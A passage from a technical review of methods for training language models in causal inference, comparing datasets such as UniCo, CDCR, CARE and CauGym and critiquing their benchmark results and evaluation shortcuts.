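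Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on UniCo's own test questions from 24.2% to 51.2%, Qwen3-8B's from 25.1% to 53.0%, and Olmo-3-7B's from 24.4% to 38.2%. One test question describes a research aircraft whose crew may deploy a dust collector. An extra sensor on board affects both whether the crew deploys the collector and whether the flight produces useful data. The question is how much deploying the collector changes the chance of useful data.

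The sensor is a confounder, and 12.9% of flights carry it. With the sensor on board, the chance of useful data is 72.8% if the crew deploys the collector and 63.3% if it doesn't. Without the sensor, the chance is 56.4% if the crew deploys the collector and 71.6% if it doesn't. Backdoor adjustment gives 0.129 × (0.728 − 0.633) + 0.871 × (0.564 − 0.716) = −0.120. The trained Qwen3-8B produced this answer.

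The untrained model answered +0.108. It tried to compare a world where every flight deploys the collector with the current mix of flights, instead of with a world where no flight deploys it. It also got the sign wrong, because the comparison it chose gives about −0.110 when calculated correctly.

Qwen3-4B improved on seven outside tests as well. The figures are accuracy, except for Com², Executable Counterfactuals and Corr2Cause, which use F1.

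| Test | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (causal questions) | Judging causes in described events | 46.0 | 55.2 |
| Com² | Decisions and changed scenarios in everyday life | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| CaLM | Many kinds of causal question | 59.3 | 70.3 |
| CLadder | Causal questions with stated probabilities | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| Executable Counterfactuals | Programs with a hidden value | 59.3 | 76.7 |
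| Corr2Cause | Causal claims based on correlations | 32.3 | 47.7 |
| CounterBench | Counterfactuals about invented events | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| Average | | 58.4 | 68.1 |

The average gain of 9.7 points is about a third of the gain on UniCo's own questions. The largest improvements were on Executable Counterfactuals and Corr2Cause. CLadder and CaLM come from other sources, but their questions cover many of the same quantities as UniCo's, so they test new wording more than new kinds of reasoning. The smallest gain was on Com², which is the least like the training questions. Qwen3-4B averaged 60.2 when trained on CauGym and 53.6 when trained on CDCR, two alternative training sets.

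Dai and colleagues ran all these tests with the Qwen3 models' thinking mode off and gave GPT-5.4-mini no extra thinking effort. After training, both Qwen3 models outscored GPT-5.4-mini, but they might not have if every model could think for longer. The training solutions could also be up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) long, so some of the gain may come from learning to write out more steps. A fair test of what the causal training added would compare the trained model with the original one in thinking mode.

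### Questions that need no causal step

Before filtering, a solver could answer 57.9% of UniCo's intervention and counterfactual questions without a causal step, using a calculation from a lower level of the causal ladder. A question about a treatment effect is one of these when simply comparing treated and untreated cases gives the right answer.

UniCo's program detects such questions by deleting the arrows that leave the treatment and checking whether any remaining connection could make treatment and outcome correlate. In the hospital example, severity still connects them, so the simple comparison misleads. In a randomised trial, no connection would remain and the comparison would be correct. Recognising that the comparison is safe takes some causal judgement, but a model that always makes the comparison will get these questions right without using that judgement.

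Models that haven't been trained on synthetic causal data do much better on questions that a simpler calculation can answer. On questions about the effect of a treatment on those who received it, Qwen3-8B was correct 46.5% of the time when the simpler calculation was enough and 6.0% when it wasn't.

Dai and colleagues used a program to reject many of the questions that, by their definition, needed no causal step. This reduced the share of such questions to 37.9%, though they had aimed to get it below 30% for every question type. The main difficulty was with questions about how much of an effect passes through a third variable, roughly 90% of which still needed no causal step. Even so, those questions were hard for Qwen3-8B, which got no more than 14% of them right. The definition also misses some shortcuts, so the true share may be higher than 37.9%.

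Filtering raised accuracy by only 1.7 points over an unfiltered training set of the same size. One reason may be that about 42% of the unfiltered questions already required a causal step, which could be enough to learn from. The test questions came from the filtered generator, but a simpler calculation could still answer many of them, so a model that had learned that shortcut would lose points on only some of them.

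### Does causal training make reasoning more faithful?

Dai and colleagues also claim that training on UniCo gives models a "causal mindset" that makes their reasoning more faithful on medical, legal and data-table questions. They measured faithfulness with a test from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which checks whether a model's stated reasoning fits and influences its answer.

The model first answers a question normally. It then answers again, but this time its reasoning begins with a flawed argument that another model wrote to lead to a particular wrong answer. Han and colleagues count the model as faithful if it meets three conditions:

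- its original reasoning and answer agree
- its second response is also coherent, so that it either follows the flawed argument or explains what is wrong with it
- the flawed argument changes its reasoning or its answer.

The average score across three models and three subjects rose by 20.2 percentage points, and the median gain was 12.1 points. More than a third of the total gain came from Qwen3-4B's score on medical questions, which rose from 31.2% to 94.6%. Most of the improvement came from the second condition. Before training, Qwen3-4B often began with the flawed argument and ended with an answer that didn't fit it.

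A model can score 100% by accepting every flawed argument and giving the wrong answer each time, so a higher score doesn't mean that the model is right more often. In one legal question, the inserted argument supported option B. The untrained Qwen3-4B chose C, although its explanation fitted B better, while the trained model followed the argument and chose B. Dai and colleagues call B correct, but the inserted arguments are meant to lead to wrong answers, so the trained model was probably misled.

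The result may not be specific to causal training, either. Other causal training sets also improved faithfulness on average, though less consistently. The comparison included no model trained on non-causal problems, so practice with any long worked solutions might also teach a model to give the answer its reasoning supports.

### What the training leaves out

Both CauSim and UniCo supply the causal model rather than teaching a system to work out from data which causal graph is correct. *FoundCause* (2026) is a specialised model that learned to recover graphs from data by training on synthetic SCMs.

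The variables are also discrete, with values such as "mild" or "severe" in CauSim and only two values each in UniCo. The training doesn't cover effects that vary smoothly with a dose or build up over time. Astorga and colleagues chose discrete values partly to keep difficult probability calculations from obscuring the causal steps.

They suggest that researchers could obtain realistic causal models by translating written knowledge into code. They tried this with the rules of the NIH Stroke Scale, which doctors use to score the severity of a stroke, and a program generated 8,000 training questions from the translated rules. On structural causal models with four to nine variables, a model trained on all 8,000 questions averaged 37%, compared with 23% for a model trained on only 400.

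But translation is unreliable. Even when the language model added one item at a time, it produced a correct version of the stroke scale in only 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 20 when it wrote everything at once. The rules are also about scoring; for example, one sets the score for loss of sensation when a patient is in the deepest level of unconsciousness. A model that learns such rules can work out how a changed observation would affect the total score, but not how a treatment would affect the patient.

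Even after training, accuracy remains low on large systems because the model must still give every variable's value. With structural causal models written by GPT-5, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on counterfactual questions from 86% to 94% for one variable, but only from 3% to 9% for ten.

### Do the gains show that data was the obstacle?

CauSim and UniCo support part of the scarcity argument, since small models improve when trained on causal questions with known answers. But the gains alone don't show whether the models' earlier training had lacked causal examples in particular.

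UniCo's results for Qwen3-4B allow a rough check because the training included questions about association, which have no causal content. The table shows unweighted averages over the question types in each group.

| Questions | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association, numerical | 32.5% | 59.8% | 27.3 |
| Intervention, numerical | 26.1% | 53.2% | 27.1 |
| Counterfactual, numerical | 16.2% | 41.5% | 25.3 |
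| Whether and how data can identify an effect, yes/no | 41.8% | 82.3% | 40.5 |

Performance on the numerical questions improved by almost the same amount at all three levels of the ladder, even though UniCo has only about a quarter as many training examples for each association type as for each type at the other levels. The simplest explanation is that the model became better at long probability calculations, which all three levels require.

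The last row is better evidence that the model learned something specifically causal. These questions ask whether observed data can determine an effect and whether a given set of variables is suitable for backdoor or front-door adjustment, so better arithmetic can't explain the gain. The untrained model scored below 50% on yes/no questions, which suggests that it also had trouble with the answer format or favoured one answer. Fixing only those problems would probably have left it close to chance, but it reached 82% after training.

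CauSim provides another reason to doubt that models struggle because they have seen too few causal systems. With the total number of questions held constant, Qwen2.5-3B scored 26.0% on nonsense words after training on 20 families of SCMs and 25.6% after training on 180. If it had needed to see many different causal systems, the additional families should have helped. It may instead have been learning a general procedure for tracing programs and applying interventions.

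Much of that ability may have been present before training. On the ASIA network, CauSim's training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 4.0% to 15.5% with one attempt per question. With several attempts, only one of which had to be correct, the untrained model scored 22.0% and the trained model 23.5%. The same pattern appeared on two other networks and on a set of converted word problems. Several attempts also allow more lucky guesses, but these results suggest that training mostly made the model more consistent at finding answers it could already reach.

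Neither project trained a second copy of its model on matched non-causal problems, which would help separate the effects of causal learning from those of practice in careful calculation. UniCo's yes/no questions about adjustment would be the best ones for comparing the two copies, because extra arithmetic practice should help least on them.

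## Can models be taught the rules and steps of causal inference?

In CauSim and UniCo, models learn a method from worked solutions to many kinds of causal question. Other projects each train one thing that researchers suspect models lack, such as the basic rules of causality, drawing a causal graph before answering, using statistical evidence, or consistency between answers about what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

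### Training on a single rule

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) train a model on many instances of one rule. Their main example is transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The rule has exceptions, such as when A affects C by two routes that cancel out, but they assume such cases don't occur. A typical training example reads "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." If the question is instead whether X3 causes X1, the answer is "No."

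The researchers trained a 67-million-parameter model from scratch, so it couldn't have learned the rule from earlier training data. It was trained on about 175,000 examples, all chains of three to six variables with names of one to three characters. One training set contained only forward chains, in which each variable causes the next one mentioned. Mixed sets also contained chains with some arrows reversed at random.

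The table shows accuracy on harder questions, where guessing would score 50%. A transformer usually receives a signal about each word's position. One version of the small model had a "rotary" signal, which encodes the distance between words, and another had no position signal. The three larger models had no special training and were given no examples.

| Test | Forward chains only, rotary | Mixed, rotary | Mixed, no signal | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Phi-3 |
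|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chains, 15 variables | 79% | 78% | 66% | 89% | 61% | 78% |
| Reversed chains, 6 variables | 20% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 62% | 69% |
| Branching graphs, 12 variables | 62% | 68% | 64% | 86% | 71% | 80% |
| Names of 8–10 characters, 9 variables | 62% | 48% | 69% | 100% | 71% | 93% |

The model trained only on forward chains got four in five of the reversed chains wrong, far worse than guessing. It had probably learned to treat whatever the text mentions earlier as the cause, the same shortcut that Llama 2 used with invented events. Mixed training removed this shortcut. But the mixed training data included some fully reversed chains, because flipping arrows at random sometimes flips all of them. One mixed set contained about 12,000 such chains, although the paper elsewhere describes them as absent from training.

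Longer names caused a different failure. With the rotary signal, the mixed model scored 51% even on three-variable chains, so it could no longer apply the rule. Without the signal, it scored 100% on those chains but did worse on long chains and branching graphs, so no version did well on every change.

### From simple rules to harder tests

Vashishtha and colleagues also taught models d-separation, the rule for using a causal graph to determine whether two variables are independent once we know certain others. In the chain A → B → C, A and C correlate, but knowing B makes them independent. If A and C both cause B, which makes B a collider, they are independent until we know B, and then they become dependent. Corr2Cause, the test of whether correlations justify a causal claim, depends on this rule.

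Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored close to 50% on d-separation in branching graphs. After fine-tuning on chains alone, it scored 80% on branching graphs with five variables and 67% on those with twelve. GPT-4 scored between 52% and 62%. What the fine-tuned model learned from chains therefore carried over to branching graphs, though less reliably as the graphs grew.

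The fine-tuned models were then tested on questions from other sources. On d-separation questions from the CLEAR test, accuracy rose from 60% to 70% for yes/no questions and from 33% to 50% for multiple choice. (The paper's introduction gives the starting yes/no score as 30%.) GPT-4 scored 63.33% and 36.67% on the two sets, which is what 19 and 11 correct answers out of 30 would give. If each set had only 30 questions, the yes/no gain amounts to three questions.

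The Corr2Cause result is more interesting because the task differs considerably from the training. Training on transitivity raised Llama's F1 from 18 to 37, compared with 29 for GPT-4. Training on d-separation raised it only to 20, even though solving the problems from scratch requires d-separation to derive a graph from the correlations. Transitivity helps only once the graph is known, by identifying indirect causes. The gain from transitivity training may therefore come partly from something other than the rule, such as a greater tendency to answer "yes". After that training, the model answered "yes" to 57% of the valid claims, up from 23%, but 72% of the claims it answered "yes" to were still false.

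A later attempt to teach the same two rules went badly. In *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, Deshmukh and Gupta (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 270M, a small pretrained model. The model trained on transitivity answered "yes" to all 50,000 test questions, and the one trained on d-separation nearly always answered "no". The second model still scored 74% because most correct answers were "no".

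Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The penalty's weight, λ, rises from 0.05 to 0.30 during training. For transitivity, the penalty is −log P(yes) if the graph contains a path from cause to effect and −log P(no) if it doesn't. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when there is a path, so the penalty is −log P(correct answer), which is the ordinary loss. As written, the formula only multiplies the loss by a number between 1.05 and 1.30, and it's hard to see how that would teach a model about graphs.

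The results don't suggest that it did. The transitivity model trained with the penalty averaged 70.4%, compared with 70.1% for Gemma before any training. Deshmukh and Gupta highlight its 97.9% on branching graphs, but it answered "yes" to only 17 of the 10,000 questions about them, and always answering "no" would have scored 98.0%.

The 67-million-parameter model went through its 175,000 training examples 100 times, whereas Gemma went through 50,000 examples three times and updated only a small set of added parameters. Gemma's failure is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning can't teach these rules. It does show that a useless model can easily look competent when the answer key is skewed.

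### Writing out the graph before answering

The CausalCoT prompt that Jin describes tells a model to identify the causal graph before calculating. Li and colleagues, whose model scored 95% on CLadder, trained models to do this instead of prompting them. Their method is called CDCR, for causal-DAG construction and reasoning (a DAG is a directed graph without cycles).

The training data came from CLadder. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was given each question and its graph. It described the variables and arrows in words, reasoned step by step from the graph and gave an answer. Examples whose answers kept disagreeing with CLadder's key were reviewed by hand or discarded, which left 6,357. Relisting each graph's variables and arrows in four random orders, with the reasoning unchanged, brought the total to 25,368. The questions are therefore much less varied than the total suggests.

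In one example, a husband affects whether his wife sets an alarm clock, and both affect whether it rings. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, disregarding his effect through his wife. The model should write out the three variables and the arrows husband → wife, husband → alarm and wife → alarm. It should then compare the husband setting the alarm with him not setting it, assuming in both cases that his wife sets it 74% of the time, as she does when he doesn't.

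| | Alarm rings if husband doesn't set it | Alarm rings if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Wife doesn't set it | 8% | 41% |
| Wife sets it | 54% | 86% |

The direct effect is 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32, so the answer is yes. CLadder's printed solution also ends with 0.32, but its last line of arithmetic comes to 0.44. CDCR's automatic check compares only final answers, so it would miss a similar error in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

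The table shows accuracy on 1,906 held-out CLadder questions. "Best prompt" is the best of five prompting methods without training. The "answers only" models trained on the same training questions with the graph and reasoning removed.

| Model | Best prompt | Trained on answers only | Trained with graph and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 74.9% | 92.4% |
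| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 67.6% | 92.8% |

For Llama and Baichuan2, most of the gain came from training on answers alone, as we would expect given the shortcuts in CLadder's questions. For the other two models, most of it came from adding the graph and reasoning. But Li and colleagues always removed these two together, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from drawing a graph and how much from practising the calculation.

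Their measurements of graph quality suggest that the calculation mattered more. GPT-4o-mini graded the graphs each model drew, apparently out of 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's average grade rose only from 8.97 to 9.17, yet its accuracy rose by 18 points. The model could already draw the graphs before training, unsurprisingly, since CLadder's questions state every arrow ("Husband has a direct effect on wife"). Llama also scored slightly lower when prompted with CausalCoT than when simply asked to think step by step.

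The gains outside CLadder were small. Li and colleagues used 212 questions from WIQA, a dataset that tests whether models can predict how a change would affect a process described in a short passage. Llama's score rose from 52.4% with the best prompt to 55.7% after training, a difference of seven questions, which is well within the sample's margin of error.

### An outside test of CDCR

Dai and colleagues trained three other models on CDCR's data and compared each with its original version on seven causal tests. The table shows how many points each score changed.

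| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | +10.8 | +7.8 | +7.5 |
| CounterBench | +2.8 | −0.9 | +18.9 |
| Corr2Cause | −0.5 | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| BBEH (causal questions) | −3.0 | +0.2 | −3.6 |
| Com² | −3.4 | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| CaLM | −13.0 | −8.8 | −2.0 |
| Executable Counterfactuals | −26.9 | −23.5 | −9.4 |
| Average | −4.8 | −3.4 | +1.6 |

Qwen3-4B's score on CLadder rose from 71.2% to 82.0%, but its average over all seven tests fell from 58.4% to 53.6%. Its average over the other six fell from 56.2% to 48.9%. Its score fell on CaLM, even though CaLM's questions cover many of the same quantities as CLadder's in different words. If the model had learned a general procedure for such questions, that score should have risen. The score fell further on Executable Counterfactuals, which consists of programs with a hidden value, perhaps partly because the model tended to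 answer every question as if it were one of CLadder's.

The comparison has weaknesses. Dai and colleagues were testing a rival to their own UniCo data, and they repeated CDCR's smaller set about five times to match the amount of training.

Each original question appears in about four versions, so the models would have seen it about 20 times, which encourages memorising. Dai and colleagues also updated all of each model's parameters, whereas Li and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters and mixed in 10,000 general instructions to preserve other abilities.

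The score of 82.0% is also puzzling because it is well below the 92% to 95% that three of the four original models achieved. It covers all 10,112 CLadder questions, including those that CDCR's data came from, so it should be easier to reach than a score on held-out questions. The outside test is good evidence that CDCR's data can narrow a model's abilities, but it doesn't closely replicate the original training.

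### Learning to use statistical evidence

CLadder's questions supply the graph, but in causal discovery the model has to find it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) began *CARE* by testing whether models use data at all. They gave models up to 200 rows of data from ASIA, a well-known medical network with eight variables, asked for the arrows in its causal graph, and scored the answers by F1.

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 100 without seeing any data when the variables had their real names, but 5 when they had random names and it was given 200 rows. Evidently its training had covered the network, or enough medicine to reconstruct it, and it got almost nothing from the data.

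Established algorithms can extract some of this information by testing which variables are independent or by searching for the graph that fits best. They scored 41 on the version with random names. Dong and colleagues report that adding the algorithms' output to the prompt made models worse, but this was true only of some models, and only when the names were real. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, fell from 98 to 84 because the algorithms' graph was poorer than the model's own knowledge. When the names were random, the output helped every model, though none did better than the algorithms alone.

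CARE fine-tunes Qwen2.5-1.5B to combine the two sources. Each training example contains variable names, data and the algorithms' output, and the target is the true graph. Some examples shuffle the names to discourage the model from relying on them. For instance, the labels "earthquake" and "alarm" might be swapped, so the correct answer is that the alarm causes the earthquake. Other examples reorder the columns or leave variables out.

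| Network | o4-mini, real names | CARE, real names | Algorithms, shuffled names | o4-mini, shuffled names | CARE, shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA (8 variables) | 99 | 100 | 36 | 15 | 46 |
| SURVEY (6) | 32 | 98 | 27 | 25 | 79 |
| EARTHQUAKE (5) | 100 | 95 | 39 | 24 | 62 |
| ALARM (37) | 49 | 99 | 33 | 42 | 62 |

These tests used new data from the same four networks that CARE trained on. When the variables had their real names, the model could have remembered the four graphs, and its score of 98 on SURVEY suggests that it did. The algorithms scored only 28 on that network and o4-mini only 32, so neither the evidence nor general knowledge seems to be enough to reach 98.

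The shuffled names are a better test because the model can't reproduce the graph from memory. CARE beat the algorithms on all four networks, so it must have used some information from the data or the algorithms' output to match the labels to their places in the graph. It still had an advantage because its training had covered each network's overall shape, which the algorithms had to infer. It scored much lower than with real names, which shows that misleading names still caused errors. Only tests on networks absent from its training could show whether CARE had learned a general way to weigh evidence.

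### Pairing what happened with what would have happened

Judging whether a cause was necessary for an outcome requires knowing both what happened and what would have happened without the cause. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained Phi-3 mini on pairs of factual and counterfactual questions.

Their main puzzle is about sweets at a party. Anna is happy with at least four and Bill with at least six. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy, or if he gets at least ten. Suppose Anna gets two, Bill seven and Dave five. The model is asked whether Dave is happy, and whether he would be if Anna were happy regardless of her sweets. The correct answers are no and yes, so Anna's happiness would have been sufficient for his. A model that gets either answer wrong will misjudge this relation, even if half of all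 its answers are right.

Hüyük and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour its better answers over its worse ones. In ordinary DPO, they judged each answer separately. In a paired version, the model answered a factual and a counterfactual question together, and they preferred pairs of answers that described the causal relation correctly. On the party puzzle, training on only factual or only counterfactual questions did not reduce mistakes about sufficiency, but the paired version reduced them substantially.

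They also tested three more realistic problems, about breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and a school mathematics question. The table shows the error rate relative to the untrained model's, so 0.5 means half as many errors and 2 means twice as many.

| Relations in training | Relation in the test | SFT, factual only | SFT, both | DPO, both | DPO, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | A → B | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
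| A → B | Another cause of B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| A → B | Another effect of A | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| A → B and B → C | A → C | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| A → C and A → B | B → C | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| A → C and B → C | A → B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Adding counterfactual questions to SFT reduced errors in five of the six rows. The models could also often combine two trained relations into a new one. But on questions about a different effect of the same cause, every method made the model worse, and the paired version doubled its errors. The model may have learned what happens to one particular outcome and given that answer when asked about another. Someone who had learned to work through a counterfactual would not make this mistake, since the method is the same for every outcome.

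These are also easy tests of transfer, because the training and test questions come from the same problem. For example, the amounts of sweets change, but the party and its rules stay the same.

### Which ingredient was missing?

The four methods assume different gaps, and their tests put different strains on what the models learned.

| Method | Supposed gap | New names or wording | New kinds of problem |
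|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic training | Rules | Near chance or moderate on long chains with longer names | Transitivity doubles Llama's F1 on Corr2Cause |
| CDCR | Drawing the graph | Large gains on held-out CLadder questions | Qwen models get worse on average, Olmo slightly better |
| CARE | Using statistical evidence | Large drop when names mislead | Main tests reuse the training networks |
| Paired questions | Consistent factual and counterfactual answers | New numbers in the same problem | Mostly better on new relations, worse on new effects of a trained cause |

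The strongest models didn't lack transitivity, since GPT-4 already applied it well without training. The rule also isn't especially causal, because replacing "causes" with "is taller than" throughout the training data would leave every answer the same. The models more plausibly lacked d-separation, on which GPT-4 did little better than guessing. But the transitivity prompt demanded only "yes" or "no", and if the d-separation prompt did too, the low scores may measure how well GPT-4 could answer without working through the paths, not whether it knew the rule.

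CDCR's results suggest that models could already draw a graph when the question described one but needed practice calculating from it. Reversing an arrow while keeping the numbers fixed, as in the hospital example, would show whether the training makes a model use its graph.

CARE addresses the most clearly documented gap, which is that models inferred little from raw data when variable names gave no clue. But reading an algorithm's output is only part of the task. Often several graphs fit the data equally well, and because CARE trains models to always return one complete graph, they get no practice in leaving an arrow undecided.

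## Does reinforcement learning teach causal inference better than worked examples?

CDCR and UniCo teach with worked examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Three studies have compared these approaches on causal questions with computable answers. Reinforcement learning usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin, but it helped little when the model could solve almost none of the questions before training.

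### One question, three kinds of training

In the hospital example, the recovery rate would be 0.10 higher if the hospital treated everybody instead of nobody. A solver who forgets about severity subtracts 0.72 from 0.58 and gets −0.14.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), somebody writes a full solution, identifying severity as a confounder and averaging over it to get 0.10. Training then makes each word of that solution more likely. The model never attempts the question itself, so its own habitual mistakes don't appear in training.

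Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a bad solution as well, such as the one that ends in −0.14. Training minimises

−log σ( β × [ log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad)) ] )

P is the probability the model currently assigns to a solution, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so training can reduce it by making the bad solution much less likely without making the good one any more likely.

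Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs only the question and the number 0.10.

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight.
2. A program gives a reward of 1 to each solution that ends in 0.10 and 0 to the others. Suppose three are correct.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward, 3/8, from each reward. The correct solutions get +0.625 and the others −0.375. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)
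4. Training makes the words of the correct solutions more likely and those of the others less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions and writes new solutions.

If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. A faulty solution still gets full reward if its final answer is 0.10.

### CauGym's results

Chen and colleagues compared these methods using CauGym, a set of 3,500 training questions about seven kinds of effect. They started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason by training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They briefly trained it on worked examples, then trained separate copies with each method.

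For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 received the formal solution to each question and explained it in ordinary language. These explanations also served as the good solutions for DPO. The bad ones came from DeepSeek-R1 working without help. When it answered a question correctly every time, a correct solution that was wordy or skipped steps was used as the bad one.

The table shows accuracy on the matching questions in CaLM, the broad test on which GPT-4 had trouble choosing adjustment variables. The last four columns are for the 14B model.

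| Task | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untrained | Warm-up only | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 84% | 74% | 76% | 59% | 63% | 85% | 99% |
| Effect with intermediate variables held fixed | 59% | 54% | 71% | 36% | 55% | 83% | 99% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 30% | 22% | 32% | 21% | 16% | 47% | 90% |
| Effect that bypasses an intermediate variable | 43% | 46% | 59% | 44% | 29% | 56% | 94% |
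| Effect that passes through it | 72% | 45% | 47% | 21% | 43% | 60% | 93% |
| Probability of necessity | 45% | 78% | 24% | 1% | 79% | 86% | 93% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 55% | 80% | 5% | 7% | 71% | 77% | 87% |
| Average | 55.4% | 57.0% | 44.8% | 27.2% | 51.0% | 70.2% | 93.5% |

DPO reached 52.4%, barely more than the warm-up. PPO, another reinforcement learning method, reached 92.1%. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing solutions within a group, so the group comparison can't be what made GRPO successful. In both PPO and GRPO, the model learns from its own current attempts.

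The comparison with SFT was not quite even. Chen and colleagues' SFT updated only a small set of added parameters, and they mention no such restriction for GRPO. GRPO also had the model write many solutions to each question, which takes far more computation. Still, GRPO beat SFT on all four of the other models they trained. It led by 30 points on an 8B Llama model and 19 on a 32B Qwen model, but by only about 10 on each of the two 7B models.

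Causal training barely changed the 14B model's mathematics performance. The model scored 93.8% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, before any causal training and 92.4% after GRPO. Before that training, it scored 27.2% on CaLM, which looks like an example of the gap between mathematics and causal reasoning.

### Reworded, padded and incomplete questions

Chen and colleagues also altered the CaLM questions in five ways. DeepSeek-R1 has no published average for the last two.

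| Change to the questions | Warm-up only | DPO | SFT | GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 47% | 48% | 62% | 88% | 65% |
| Reworded, with the name of the task removed | 34% | 32% | 40% | 90% | 38% |
| Only questions that require backdoor adjustment | 39% | 39% | 54% | 87% | 41% |
| Two superfluous facts added | 50% | 48% | 66% | 92% | – |
| Two necessary facts removed | 52% | 55% | 54% | 87% | – |

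GRPO keeps its lead under all five changes, so the model had not merely memorised CaLM's wording. The largest difference comes from removing the name of the task, such as "effect of treatment on the treated", which lowers SFT's score by 31 points and GRPO's by about three.

That resistance depended on details of the training. When Chen and colleagues stopped rewarding the model for setting out its reasoning in a fixed format, it still scored 94% on the original questions but only 65% without task names. When they trained it only on questions with meaningful variable names, it scored 89% on the original questions and 53% without task names.

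The test with missing facts is weaker evidence. Every question has had necessary facts removed, and the prompt includes an instruction to reply "LACK_CONDITION" if a question can't be solved, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100%. In one printed example, the task is to find the upper limit on the probability that excellent attendance would have given a student strong leadership skills. With all the facts, the standard formula gives (0.6751 − 0.4349) / 0.1426, or about 1.68, so the limit is 1, because a probability can't exceed 1. A solver without the two removed facts can still correctly answer 1, but that answer would count as wrong.

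### Why did the untrained models score so low?

Some of the untrained models' scores are too low to be measures of causal reasoning. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averaged 5.9%. It scored zero on four tasks and 0.4% on another, calculating the average effect of a treatment, where o3 scored 84%. The untrained Qwen3-4B, about a sixtieth of the size, scored 59.3% when Dai and colleagues tested it on a broader selection of CaLM's questions. Qwen3-235B most likely scored so low because its answers didn't fit the required form. The questions typically require a number to four decimal places, sometimes with a yes or no, and the scoring accepts only exact matches.

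The answer key also follows conventions that the questions don't state. In the question about traffic congestion and appearance, the key's answer of "yes, 0.3847" comes from subtracting the counterfactual probability from the actual one. A solver who calculated the change caused by congestion would answer "no, −0.3847" and be marked wrong.

DeepSeek-R1's results support this explanation. Its accuracy rose from 57.0% to 65.2% when the questions were reworded, although rewording should make a test harder or leave its difficulty unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 reworded the questions itself, and its version of the traffic question asks whether high appearance would have become *less* likely, which makes the printed answer, "yes", correct. Its accuracy rose by 8 to 27 points on the five yes-or-no tasks and fell on necessity and sufficiency, which require only a number.

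Removing the task's name makes the question ambiguous in a different way. The traffic question then asks whether the probability would be lower and requests "the calculation result", which could mean the difference between the two probabilities or just the new probability, 0.0511. DeepSeek-R1's score on the average effect of a treatment fell 52 points without the task names. GRPO's 90% shows that its model had learned which number CauGym counts as correct, but this is different from understanding effects better.

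The warm-up's results also suggest that the model had trouble partly because it didn't know which formula the test expected. A small number of worked examples raised its accuracy on the probability of necessity from 1% to 79%, and necessity and sufficiency together account for about 85% of the warm-up's total gain. The model solves 94% of competition problems, so it could probably do this arithmetic before the warm-up.

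Conventions can't easily explain why GRPO did so much better than SFT, because the SFT solutions spelled them out. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of mistakes on CaLM, the SFT model chose the wrong adjustment variables on 19% of questions, averaged over the seven tasks, compared with 3% for the GRPO model. Choosing these variables is a causal step, and the difference in how often the models got it wrong accounts for about two thirds of the gap between them.

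However, the questions make this step easier than it sounds, because the printed examples state only the probabilities that the formula needs. In one, talent affects both market demand and stress. The text gives the chance of low stress separately for high and low talent, along with how common each talent level is. A solver can tell from those numbers, without the graph, that the calculation must average over talent. GRPO's 92% on questions with superfluous facts shows that its model doesn't simply use every number in the text. But in the printed example, the added facts are about a variable unrelated to the question, so they are easy to ignore.

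### CauGym's data on tests from other sources

CauGym takes its training questions from a copy of CaLM's generator, and its five altered tests are modified CaLM questions. In the comparison with o3, therefore, only the CauGym-trained model had practised on CaLM-style questions.

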